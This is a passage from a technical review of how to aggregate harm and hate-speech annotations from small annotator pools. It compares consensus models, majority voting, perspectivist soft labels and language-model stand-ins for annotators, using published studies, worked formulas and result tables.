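The models so far can't predict the answer for a post that nobody has labelled, because they estimate each item's answer separately. iDLC-CCT, the model in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, links the items to each other. A pretrained neural network first turns each item $k$ into a list of several hundred numbers, $\phi_k$, such that similar items get similar lists. Each group $v$ has a list of weights, $\omega_v$, and the group's consensus about the item is the weighted sum

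$$T_{vk}=\phi_k\,\omega_v^{\top}.$$

Once the model has learned the weights from labelled items, it can calculate a consensus for a new item. It also accounts for each annotator's competence and response biases, and for each item's difficulty. A Dirichlet process prior lets the model add groups as needed to fit the data, up to a limit.

Gürkan and Suchow, who developed the model, tested it on 40 sets of ratings about faces, risks, food, leaders and jokes. In each set, they held back about a fifth of the items and used the model to predict their ratings. The model explained an average of 33% of the variance with one group and 41% with several. The original consensus model can only predict the same value for every unseen item, so it could not do well on this test, and it explained almost none of the variance in nearly every dataset.

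The results varied widely by topic. The model explained 67% of the variance in ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked, but only 9% of the variance in guesses about whether a person was gay. In the smallest pool, which had 19 food experts, the version with several groups did no better than the version with one.

A team also shouldn't read much into the number of groups. The model found several groups in leadership ratings of 293 well-known people. When Gürkan and Suchow held one parameter constant at a time, the number ranged from one to ten. It fell to one when the model no longer allowed for some raters using the ends of the scale more than others. The groups also didn't correspond clearly to the raters' demographics.

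The model performed well with few items. When trained on 10% of the leadership items, it explained 17% of the variance in ratings of the others, about half of what it explained with the full training set. But that study had 210 participants, and a local pool usually has thousands of items and three people, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would perform there. With 300 weights to learn for each group, it would also learn the three annotators' shared mistakes and apply them to every similar post.

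The model also borrows information from the neural network's representations. If the network was trained on little Hausa and represents friendly and insulting uses of *Aboki* similarly, the model will predict similar harm for both until it learns the difference from local labels.

### Do the models beat a majority vote?

Most teams still settle disagreements by majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, lists 48 that do. Whether they lose much by it depends on the annotators. Wullschleger and colleagues compared several models with majority voting on six datasets whose true labels experts had confirmed. The table shows the four datasets with fewer than six labels per item. The scores are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The item-response model in the last column assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends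 on the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Spread of annotators' accuracy | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE | Item-response model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of ten kinds of object | 3.0 | 6 points | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| Music genres | 4.2 | 24 points | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Photos of look-alike animals | 5.0 | 15 points | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.825 |
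| Film reviews | 5.6 | 17 points | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.916 | 0.918 |

The models clearly help on three datasets. On the one with three labels per item they add nothing, and Dawid–Skene does slightly worse than the vote. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) also describes three or fewer labels per item as difficult for such models. But the dataset in the first row also has the most similar annotators (the spread is the standard deviation of their accuracy), and weighting people differently can't help much when they are all about equally good. When Wullschleger and colleagues reduced the animal photos to between one and four labels each, the item-response models still did better than majority voting. Their advantage grew when some annotators' labels were replaced with random ones.

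A trained local pool probably resembles the first row more than the others. For such a pool, a model's probabilities may be more useful than its labels. On the first dataset, using vote shares as probabilities gave a mean squared error of 0.164. The item-response model reduced this to 0.133, although its labels were no more accurate. Paun and colleagues found that setting aside the items with a model's least certain predictions made the remaining labels more accurate. A team could send those items to further annotators.

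Their own comparison, mostly with seven to ten labels per item, shows the same mixed pattern. On two small datasets, the models were no better than voting. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, hierarchical Dawid–Skene and MACE labelled 93% of items correctly, compared with 90% for voting. On *Phrase Detectives*, which has many weak players, Dawid–Skene labelled 94% correctly, compared with 88% for voting.

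### Frogs and the missing test on harm

Thorpe and colleagues tested a hierarchical consensus model on a labelling task much like a content moderator's. Volunteers listened to 1,260 half-minute recordings from a pool in Australia and reported which frog species they heard. In the first study, one set of volunteers listened for five species of tree frog and another for four species of ground frog. To check their answers, an expert also labelled every recording. After exclusions, each recording had about four labels per species.

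The model agreed with the expert more often than a majority vote did for all seven species present, by 3 to 14 percentage points. That comparison favors the model, because the researchers chose its threshold for "yes" afterwards, using the expert's answers. When they chose the threshold for vote counts the same way, the model's lead fell to between 0 and 7 points.

In the second study, volunteers listened to the same recordings for only two species, both threatened, of which only the giant burrowing frog was present. For this frog, the model matched the expert 73% of the time and the majority vote matched the expert 74% of the time, compared with 79% and 67% in the first study. Each recording had slightly more labels per species than before, about five, but each volunteer had answered roughly half as many questions. Thorpe and colleagues think the model had too little information about each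 person to tell good listeners from poor ones. If so, a small pool has one advantage over a crowd, because each member answers thousands of questions.

The frog recordings also show that models of this kind cannot correct errors that annotators share. The expert heard the Blue Mountains tree frog in under 4% of the recordings, but the model estimated that the frog called in most of them. Volunteers may have confused it with a common species that makes a similar grumbling call. Because their errors agreed, the model treated them as correct answers. Wullschleger and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which the model gives a low ability score to an annotator with a valid minority view.

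None of these tests used harm labels. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies consensus theory to language models, says that the theory's use in machine learning and language processing "remains limited". The nearest application to harm may be *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024), which fitted a consensus model with several groups to a survey of 2,105 American adults. Some questions were about how responsible it is to use AI for purposes such as deepfakes and facial recognition. The model found four groups, the largest with 1,217 people. But respondents gave their personal attitudes, and there was no key to check the groups' answers against. There appears to be no published test of whether a consensus model recovers a community's harm norms better than a majority vote does.

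To compare the model with the majority vote, a team could ask a larger group of residents, once, what most people in their community would call harmful, and treat their answers as correct. It could then check which method comes closer to those answers using only the three regular annotators' labels. If the two methods disagreed on 10% of the items and the model was three percentage points more accurate, the test would need about 440 items to detect the difference.

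## What does perspectivist annotation keep, and can a small pool support it?

A consensus model gives each post one label. Suppose two annotators call a joke about a religious minority harmless and the third, who belongs to that minority, calls it harmful. The third judgment lowers the model's confidence in the label but is otherwise lost. In perspectivist annotation, the team collects, publishes and models individual judgments without reducing them to a single label. Supporters argue that majority labels discard the views of whoever is outnumbered, and that disagreement carries information about the post and its readers.

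The outnumbered annotators may belong to the group a post attacks. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicted individual annotators' ratings from their demographics and from survey answers about their experiences online. Such predictions can flag posts on which the targeted group would probably disagree with the majority.

### What each side assumes

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, compare perspectivism with the older practice of averaging labels or taking a vote.

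| | Averaging or voting | Perspectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Why annotators disagree | They are careless, inexperienced or biased | They often have different experiences or values |
| What the labels estimate | One true answer | Several views, more than one of which may be reasonable |
| Where disagreement matters | In a few "subjective" tasks | In most tasks, including whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird" |

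They trace part of the older view to a confusion between two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. If that annotator knows more about the people affected, the average may instead reflect the other annotators' prejudice.

Voting also causes problems even when a team only wants to know what the community thinks. The average of a few annotators is often far from the community's average, and a vote moves the estimate further away by dropping the minority's answers.

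Fleisig and colleagues also find weak assumptions in perspectivist work. Many studies treat demographic groups as the main source of disagreement, although demographics explain only a little of it. Perspectivists also lose the usual check on quality, because low agreement no longer shows that an annotator did poor work. One remedy is to include control items on which nobody could reasonably disagree. Most perspectivist studies still score their models against the majority label, which penalises a model for correctly predicting a dissenter's label.

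### Ways of keeping the disagreement

The simplest method is to publish one column per annotator. This takes almost no extra work because the labels already exist. In a pool of three, however, a column headed "woman, 24, Hausa" may identify the annotator.

A team can also train a classifier on soft labels. If two of three annotators call a post harmful, the target is 0.67 instead of 1. During training, the program adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty such as

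$$-s\ln p-(1-s)\ln(1-p),$$

where $s$ is the share of annotators who said "harmful" and $p$ is the classifier's predicted probability of harm. The penalty is smallest when $p=s$. For $s=0.67$ it is 0.64 at $p=0.67$ and 1.54 at $p=0.99$, so the classifier does worse by being too sure. With a majority label, $s$ becomes 1 and the same formula pushes $p$ towards certainty.

Soft labels record how many annotators dissented but not which ones. A classifier with one output per annotator keeps both pieces of information. Its outputs share a network that turns the text into numbers, and each output is trained on one person's labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga summarise other designs in the Arabic study below. One trains a separate model for each group of like-minded annotators. Another, called jury learning, predicts every annotator's answer and lets the user choose whose answers count. A moderator could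 then ask for a panel made up mostly of women when judging posts about women.

### What majority voting removed from HateXplain

Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 20,148 posts in the HateXplain dataset as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. A majority vote therefore removes at least about 7,500 individual judgments from the training data, roughly one in six.

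Annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test data. They disagreed on 68% of posts with the final label "offensive", 51% of those labelled hate speech and 36% of those labelled normal. On 405 of the 950 posts (42.6%), all their labels were either "hate speech" or "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise these posts and infer that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places.

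For a harm label, the other 545 posts matter more. On each, at least one annotator chose "normal" and another chose "offensive" or "hate speech", so the vote decided whether the post was labelled harmful at all.

Most disputes between "hate speech" and "offensive" probably weren't due to carelessness, because the crowdworkers had apparently read the same words and judged them differently. They had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues measured each pair's overlap as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted. The overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who agreed. Among the pairs who disagreed, 58% had an overlap above one half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. But the data don't record who the annotators were, so we can't tell from them whether the outvoted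 judgments came from minority communities, as the paper's title may suggest.

The team then trained three classifiers:

| Trained on | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong about "hate speech" or "offensive" disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One output for each of 106 annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

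Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't repair the labels and that teams should change the annotation instead, for example by using a graded scale of harm. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it measures accuracy as agreement with the majority label, which is not what soft labels are for. The classifier with 106 outputs also averaged them for every post, which turns individual predictions into something like a vote. Its lower confidence could help a moderator find doubtful posts if it stays confident about clear ones.

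### Three annotators for each Arabic dialect

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested the same methods on annotator pools of the size most local teams have. Their dataset, MuDAS, contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labeled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not, so nine people labeled the whole dataset. Each group of three had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31.

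Annotators had to be citizens of the country who were born there and still lived there. A pilot had required only residence, and the researchers added the other two criteria after some participants' answers differed markedly from the rest. Matching annotators to a dialect makes sense, but adding a filter in response to disagreement can also remove perspectives.

The trios split on 34% of the comments. The annotators answered 95% to 100% of the hidden control items correctly, and on average they gave the same answer to 93% of the 96 comments they saw twice. If all three shared one standard and only made slips as often as those repeats suggest, they would split on about 10% of comments. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences between people. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of comments sexist and another 55%, while the three Egyptians ranged from 32% to 36%.

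Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic text classifiers, MARBERT and AraBERT, with majority labels, soft labels and one output per annotator. They scored each version in two ways. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "sexist" and "not sexist", using the majority label as the truth. The Manhattan distance compares the predicted and actual distributions of votes. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$2\,|s-\hat{s}|,$$

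where $s$ is the share of annotators who said "sexist" and $\hat{s}$ is the predicted share. It runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2. The table shows averages over both classifiers and all three dialects.

| Trained on | Macro-F1 | Manhattan distance | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.751 | 0.508 | 25 points |
| Soft labels | 0.751 | 0.486 | 24 points |
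| One output per annotator | 0.755 | 0.470 | 24 points |

Keeping the disagreement, rather than training on majority labels, did not lower Macro-F1, but it brought predictions only slightly closer to the annotators' judgments. The change in distance was statistically significant in five of 16 comparisons, with predictions moving closer in four and further away in one.

These averages hide a trade-off. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments in seven of eight cases, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. A classifier that becomes less confident about every comment would produce this pattern. If it lowers its predicted probability of "sexist" from 0.9 to 0.8, the distance to the annotators' labels falls from 0.47 to 0.27 for a comment that two of three annotators labelled sexist, but rises from 0.2 to 0.4 for one that all three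 labelled sexist.

To do better, a classifier would have to identify which comments divide people. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured this ability as the chance that a random contested comment gets a more uncertain prediction than a random unanimous one, where guessing would score 50%. The Arabic classifiers scored 58% to 67%, and a simple model based only on which words occur scored 59% to 60%. The versions with one output per annotator predicted splits slightly less often than the annotators split, and often on different comments.

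All the models made more mistakes on contested comments. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general language model, and the classifiers trained on majority labels were wrong on 30% to 45% of them, compared with 9% to 23% of unanimous comments. An annotator drawn at random from the trio would also be marked wrong on a third of the contested comments, because one of the three is always outvoted. The errors that Bazaid and Zubiaga examined by hand included 19 derogatory generalisations about women with the majority label "not sexist". For 14 of these, one annotator had chosen "sexist", so a model that agreed with that annotator was marked wrong.

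GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained classifiers had similar Macro-F1 scores on the combined test set (0.80 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.77 for AraBERT) but erred in opposite directions. Of 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist, 35 were religious or modesty prescriptions, such as a reminder that the hijab is obligatory. All three annotators had labeled 23 of those 35 not sexist. The trained classifiers missed statements that prescribe gender roles, such as the claim that a wife's duty is to obey. This difference matters to people whose comments a platform removes, but a single score against the majority label doesn't show it.

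The study provides little evidence about how the three countries compare. By majority vote, annotators labelled 49% of the Moroccan comments sexist and 35% of the Egyptian ones, but each country had its own annotators and its own comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have annotators from each country judge some of the other countries' comments, and to recruit new Egyptian annotators to relabel a sample.

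### How shared tasks score disagreement

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a shared task, a competition in which research teams used the same data and rules to build systems that learn from disagreement. An earlier edition covered misogyny and hate speech, but the 2025 data covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another.

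Teams could predict the distribution of answers to each item, each annotator's answer, or both. The organisers scored predicted distributions by Manhattan distance for yes-or-no questions and by Wasserstein distance for rating scales. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. In one example, four people rated on a scale from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. A system that predicts 1 for all four, close to their average, is off by 4, 2, 3 and 4 points, so its distance is 3.25. A system that predicts a split, with two ratings of −2 and two of 4, has a distance of 0.75.

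The scores for individual annotators look encouraging for small pools. For irony and inference, the table gives the share of answers the best system got wrong. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it gives the average distance between the best system's prediction and the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale.

| Data | Annotators in total | Best system | Always predicting the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
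| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

In the last two datasets, the same four people labelled the 500 items, so a system could learn each person's habits well. But the annotators also explained every answer in writing, and the leading systems used those explanations. A written reason often reveals the answer, so a team whose annotators only tick a box shouldn't expect similar results. Leonardelli and colleagues note that every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the scores measure how well systems predict people they have already seen. A platform also needs to know how everyone else will react.

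The EXIST competition, which is about sexism, is closer to harm labelling. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, describe two kinds of scoring. The hard evaluation compares a system's single answer with the majority label and leaves out items without a majority. For tweets, which had six annotators each, this removes the three-to-three ties. The soft evaluation compares the predicted and actual shares of votes, and gives more weight to levels of agreement that are rare. If one tweet in eight gets at least five of six votes for "sexist", predicting that level carries 3 bits of information, because $-\log_2(1/8)=3$. If half of the tweets get at least two votes, predicting that level carries 1 bit. For one category, the score is

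$$2I_{\text{system}}+2I_{\text{annotators}}-3I_{\text{larger}},$$

where each $I$ is a number of bits and $I_{\text{larger}}$ belongs to the higher of the two levels. If the annotators' level carries 1 bit, a perfect prediction scores 1 and no prediction scores −1. A system that overshoots to the 3-bit level also scores 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −1, so exaggerating the agreement is no better than saying nothing.

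The organisers then rescale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving no answer. On tweets, the 65 systems averaged 0.49 and the best reached 0.67. According to UNED's *Why EXIST?*, the organisers kept only memes and videos for the 2026 edition and recorded some viewers' eye movements, brain activity and other bodily reactions. In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) found almost nothing in the brain recordings that distinguished sexist memes from others.

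They trained their system on soft labels, and it ranked fourth in the soft evaluation of whether memes are sexist but only 14th in the hard one. They had not tuned it for hard labels, so doing that might have narrowed the gap. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that the reverse happened in 2023, when the winner of the hard evaluation finished between 14th and 16th in the soft one. Evidently, a system that is good at predicting the majority label isn't necessarily good at predicting how annotators divide, or vice versa.

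Systems are still poor at the second skill. Fasulo and colleagues won the soft evaluation for types of sexism with a score of 0.35. The system in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) scored 0.32 on the intention behind a meme, compared with 0.28 for a baseline that uses only the overall distribution of answers.

### The people who are hardest to predict

Perspectivist models predict dissenters worst, even though they are supposed to preserve dissent. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and examined whose answers they predicted badly. The squared prediction error, which could be at most 1, rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation by which an annotator disagreed more with the others. For yes-or-no predictions, that is 2.5 more wrong answers per 100.

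The result does not prove that the algorithms neglect unpopular opinions, because careless annotators also disagree more with others, and no algorithm can predict random answers. Whatever the cause, a team can't assume that a model with one output per annotator represents all its annotators equally well.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found that annotators who had labelled more items were not significantly easier to predict than others in the same dataset. They did not test whether an annotator becomes easier to predict after labelling more, so the result does not show that a small pool gains nothing from its thousands of labels per person.

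### Three votes against two

Suppose three of five annotators call a post harmful and two do not. A perspectivist may want to know what share of the community would call it harmful. If every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

$$\frac{3+1}{5+2}\approx 0.57,$$

with a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.88. Anything from a small minority to a large majority of the community might agree.

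In a consensus model, the same votes are evidence about one answer key. With a competence of 0.7, each annotator is right 85% of the time, so each vote changes the odds by a factor of 5.7. Starting from even odds, a one-vote lead for "harmful" gives a probability of 0.85 that the answer in the key is "harmful".

These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. The 0.57 estimates the share of people who would say "harmful", and the 0.85 is the probability that "harmful" is the right answer, assuming there is one. If the consensus model were true, the share of people saying "harmful" could only be 85% or 15%, depending on which answer is right, so it could not be 57%.

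The two readings differ more when there are more annotators. If 30 of 50 say "harmful", the estimated share is 0.60, with an interval from about 0.46 to 0.72, so the community looks divided. The consensus model, however, gives odds of about 34 million to 1 that the correct answer is "harmful". But if 85% of people give the correct answer, a split as close as 30 to 20 would occur on only about one item in 60,000, so the team would notice that the model doesn't fit. With five annotators, a three-to-two split would occur on 16% of items, so it wouldn't alert the team to a poor fit.

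The table applies both calculations to a pool of three, with the same competence and even prior odds.

| Votes for "harmful" | Estimated share of the community | 95% interval | Probability that the key says "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Two | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.85 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.81 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.60 | 0.005 |

Even when three annotators all agree, they are too few to show whether most of the community does. The intervals also assume that the team chose its annotators at random, which is not the case when it recruits through professional networks.

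The estimated share suits annotators who gave their own reactions, and the answer key suits those who reported what most people in the town would say. A soft label of 0.67 estimates the share of people who agree only in the first case. Because the label looks the same in both cases, a team that publishes soft labels should state which question its annotators answered.

### Is every view of racism equally valid?

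Perspectivism fits matters of taste well, because two people can disagree about whether a film is funny without either being mistaken. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that racism and sexism are different, and that treating every annotator's answer as valid gives someone who misses a racist stereotype the same standing as someone who recognises it.

They argue that offence is different from hate. Offence is a feeling, so only the person who has it can report it. Stereotypes are shared within a culture, so researchers can catalogue them, and people usually know them whether or not they believe them. Annotators can therefore be right or wrong about whether a post draws on a stereotype from a given culture and period, even if no reader takes offence. For example, "Women need to be protected" may please many readers, but it still treats women as weaker.

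On this view, annotators who disagree about sexism differ in their ability to see it or their willingness to name it. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a study in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying racism against Black people. They add that people avoid calling a statement homophobic if they agree with it, because they don't want the word applied to themselves. They recommend asking whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group, recording offence separately, and recruiting annotators who have experienced or studied the prejudice in question. Annotators should also be able to say that they lack the experience to judge an item.

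This resembles the consensus model, which also assumes one right answer and annotators of unequal competence. But in the consensus model, competence is measured by agreement with the other annotators, while Cercas Curry and colleagues trust people with relevant experience, who may be outnumbered.

A perspectivist can reply that keeping an answer doesn't mean endorsing it. If a dataset includes individual labels and not just the majority label, its users can give more weight to women's or experts' judgments of sexism. The objection therefore applies to soft labels that weight every vote equally, and much less to publishing the votes. Zeerak Talat co-wrote both *Subjective Isms?* and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, and both papers describe experience as a form of expertise that an average can hide.

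Another reply is that somebody still has to decide which annotators are competent. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to find annotators with the right background for every item, or to know what that background is. They also accept that belonging to the targeted group is not always enough, and that norms are unclear in borderline cases, where much of the annotation takes place.

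Their position is hardest to apply where a community's own standard is in dispute. The three annotators who labeled advice about women's dress as not sexist may have reported their community's norm accurately. Someone who defines sexism as any stereotype about women's proper role might label the same comments sexist. Both answers are about culture, the first about what the community condemns and the second about what it believes about women. A team could record both by asking separate questions.

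### A model of three people

Perspectivist annotation can only keep the perspectives that are in the pool. If 20% of a community holds a distinct view of what is harmful, there is a 51% chance that three randomly chosen annotators will include nobody who holds it. It takes 14 annotators to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and 29 if the group makes up 10% of the community. When one such person is in a pool of three, a soft label makes the group look like a third of the community.

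Three-person soft labels are also a poor training target for predicting the community's opinion. When 60% of people find a joke harmful, the average of three annotators typically misses that share by 28 points, so a classifier could reproduce such labels perfectly and still be that far off. Small pools also make labels coarse. Two students labelled each EXIST video, so the only possible values are 0%, 50% and 100%.

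More labels from the same people don't solve this problem. Bazaid and Zubiaga themselves write that three annotators cannot represent the range of views in their community.

Majority labels have the same weakness, since they depend on the same three people, and they don't show how few annotators there were. Publishing the individual answers at least lets readers see that "67% harmful" means two people out of three. It also lets the team add a fourth annotator's answers later, or check whether the same person dissents on every post about religion. Three annotators are enough for these purposes, as long as the team describes the columns as three people's judgments and does not present their average as a community's opinion.

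## Can language models stand in for missing annotators?

A language model can label a whole collection cheaply, without anyone having to read the abuse. A team with only three annotators might therefore prompt a model to answer as a member of the community, such as a forty-year-old market trader from Kano. The team could repeat this with other models and other invented members, then add each set of answers to its dataset as a new column. Ten such columns would give a consensus model 13 annotators instead of three. This works only if the models know the community's norm and make different mistakes from one another.

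### Simulated members

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for using language models in place of missing annotators in *CAReDiO*, which bases its method on cultural consensus theory. For each culture, they had GPT-5 play seven roles: three ordinary people with different backgrounds, three experts such as sociologists, and one researcher from another culture. In each role, GPT-5 answered multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, and an answer counted as correct if it was the most common one in that country.

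A single role was right 58.6% of the time on average, and the consensus of all seven roles was right 59.9% of the time. The gain from consensus was largest in Poland (2.9 points) and smallest in the United States (0.7). Telling the model which culture to answer for made a much bigger difference. In the main experiment, GPT-5 scored 46% on these surveys without a role and 60% with one.

Yao and colleagues then used a larger set of roles to write and select training examples for 15 cultures. On tests of cultural knowledge, opinions and values, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 62.5 out of 100 after this training, 59.4 when only prompted to play a role, and 53.2 with neither. Native annotators in four countries also preferred the trained model's answers. Models evidently contain usable knowledge about many cultures, but none of these tests involved labeling harm.

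The results support treating each role as another annotator less strongly. For Mexico, a single role was right on 59% of questions, but two roles agreed with each other on 79% on average. The roles must share most of their mistakes, because if their mistakes were unrelated, two roles would agree on at most $0.59^2 + 0.41^2 = 52\%$ of questions, even with only two possible answers per question.

Simulated panels also pass the usual test for a shared norm too easily. The test requires the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had one model play four people from each of 20 countries and judge 310 moral dilemmas. All 20 panels passed, typically with a ratio of about 23. The paper concludes that each panel shares a coherent consensus, but one model produced all four sets of answers, so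 they would probably agree whether or not the country's residents do.

### Comparing two consensuses

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor tested whether models reproduce the consensus of people. They used World Values Survey answers from ten countries, five with little ethnic diversity (such as Japan and Greece) and five with more (such as Peru and Malaysia). The 146 questions covered 12 domains, including religion, corruption and migration. They asked ten models to answer the same questions as someone from each country would, using six prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

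They fitted one consensus model to the people and another to the language models, and compared the two with two measures. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two answer keys agree after rounding to the nearest point on the scale. The difference in variance compares how strongly each group agrees internally:

$$\Delta_{VE} = VE_{\text{models}} - VE_{\text{people}}.$$

Here $VE$ is the share of variance that the strongest pattern of agreement explains. A positive difference means the models agree with each other more than people do. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the more diverse countries and the second is for the less diverse ones.

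| Domain | Questions with matching keys | Difference in variance explained, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100%, 80% | +17, +18 |
| Corruption | 80%, 88% | +23, +12 |
| Science and technology | 36%, 48% | +20, +15 |
| Economic values | 28%, 32% | +14, +8 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44%, 36% | −3, −31 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly found the right answers but exaggerated how much people agree. On science and economics, the models agreed with each other, but their answers mostly differed from people's. The second pattern is more dangerous for a team with three annotators, because a consensus model would treat the language models' agreement as knowledge. On well-being, the models agreed less strongly than people in the less diverse countries did.

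Some of these differences may come from the questions. Corruption answers used a four-point scale and science answers a ten-point scale, so an exact match was harder on science. The well-being questions asked how often a family had gone without food or shelter, which depends on experience, not shared norms. Both domains seem to have had only about five questions, well below the 20 that Weller recommends. The competence formula also ignores the sign of a respondent's value on the main pattern, so someone who consistently contradicted the consensus would count as competent.

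Pothugunta and Lalor found that when they fitted people and models together, some models had higher competence than the average person in several domains. They warn against interpreting this as better cultural knowledge. They also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and no one appears to have repeated the study with models from 2026.

A model may also fail to separate its own view from most people's, and a local harm label depends on both. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with everyday statements and whether most others would. The models gave different answers to the two questions only about 10% of the time. On a combined score for sharing the majority's view and predicting it, 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. If models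 treat the two questions alike when labelling harm, rewording the question won't reveal a norm that people follow but privately reject.

### Tests on hateful and offensive language

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments. The models chose among six labels, including "offensive", "harmful" and "not hateful", and the majority vote of three graduate students served as the correct answer. The prompt also gave the model an identity, such as female, Hindu or journalist, and Hasan and colleagues checked how often changing only the identity changed the label.

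None of the models met the standard for a human-like annotator, which required, among other things, an F1 score of at least 85%. GPT-4o Mini scored 42% when told it was a politician. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels when "journalist" was replaced with "not journalist", while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 changed fewer than 1% when "female" was replaced with "not female". The models' explanations closely resembled the students' even when the labels were wrong, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that a label is correct.

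The scores are low partly because of the task. The labels overlap, and scores rose when Hasan and colleagues reduced the number of options. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better, although GPT-5.6 Terra still misjudged religious advice in the Arabic comments.

The study also treats any change in a model's label across assigned identities as bias. That makes sense for a model applying a fixed policy, but a model standing in for different people should sometimes give different answers. If its label never changes, it adds no new opinions, however many identities it is given. Frequent changes might match real differences between groups or might be spurious, and only answers from real members of those groups could show which.

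Smaller choices also change the labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs. The designs used the same definitions but varied whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, whether it judged both categories together, and whether it had to state its confidence.

| Comparison | Median kappa |
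|---|---|
| Same model and design, run three times | 0.91 |
| Same model, different design | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority of human annotators | 0.54 |

Language models labelled between 14.5% and 53.0% of the same tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and design. A team might use one of these figures as its base rate when an annotator labels a post "harmful". If that label multiplies the odds that the post is harmful by eight, the probability that it is harmful would be 58% with the lowest figure and 90% with the highest.

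Human annotators are sensitive to task design too. Across designs that didn't ask for confidence, the estimated share of hate speech varied 1.9 times as much for models as for people, and the share of offensive language 1.4 times as much. Judging both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 percentage points but raised the models' share by about 3. A team therefore can't use a pilot with people to predict how its prompt will affect a model.

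### Counting the votes

Even a panel of fairly accurate models provides little evidence if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ annotators are equally accurate, each one's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two annotators' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

With $m$ independent annotators it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of annotators:

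$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten models whose errors have a correlation of $\rho=0.6$ count as $10/(1+9\times0.6)=10/6.4$, or about 1.6 annotators. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is about 1.7 here.

| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
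| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

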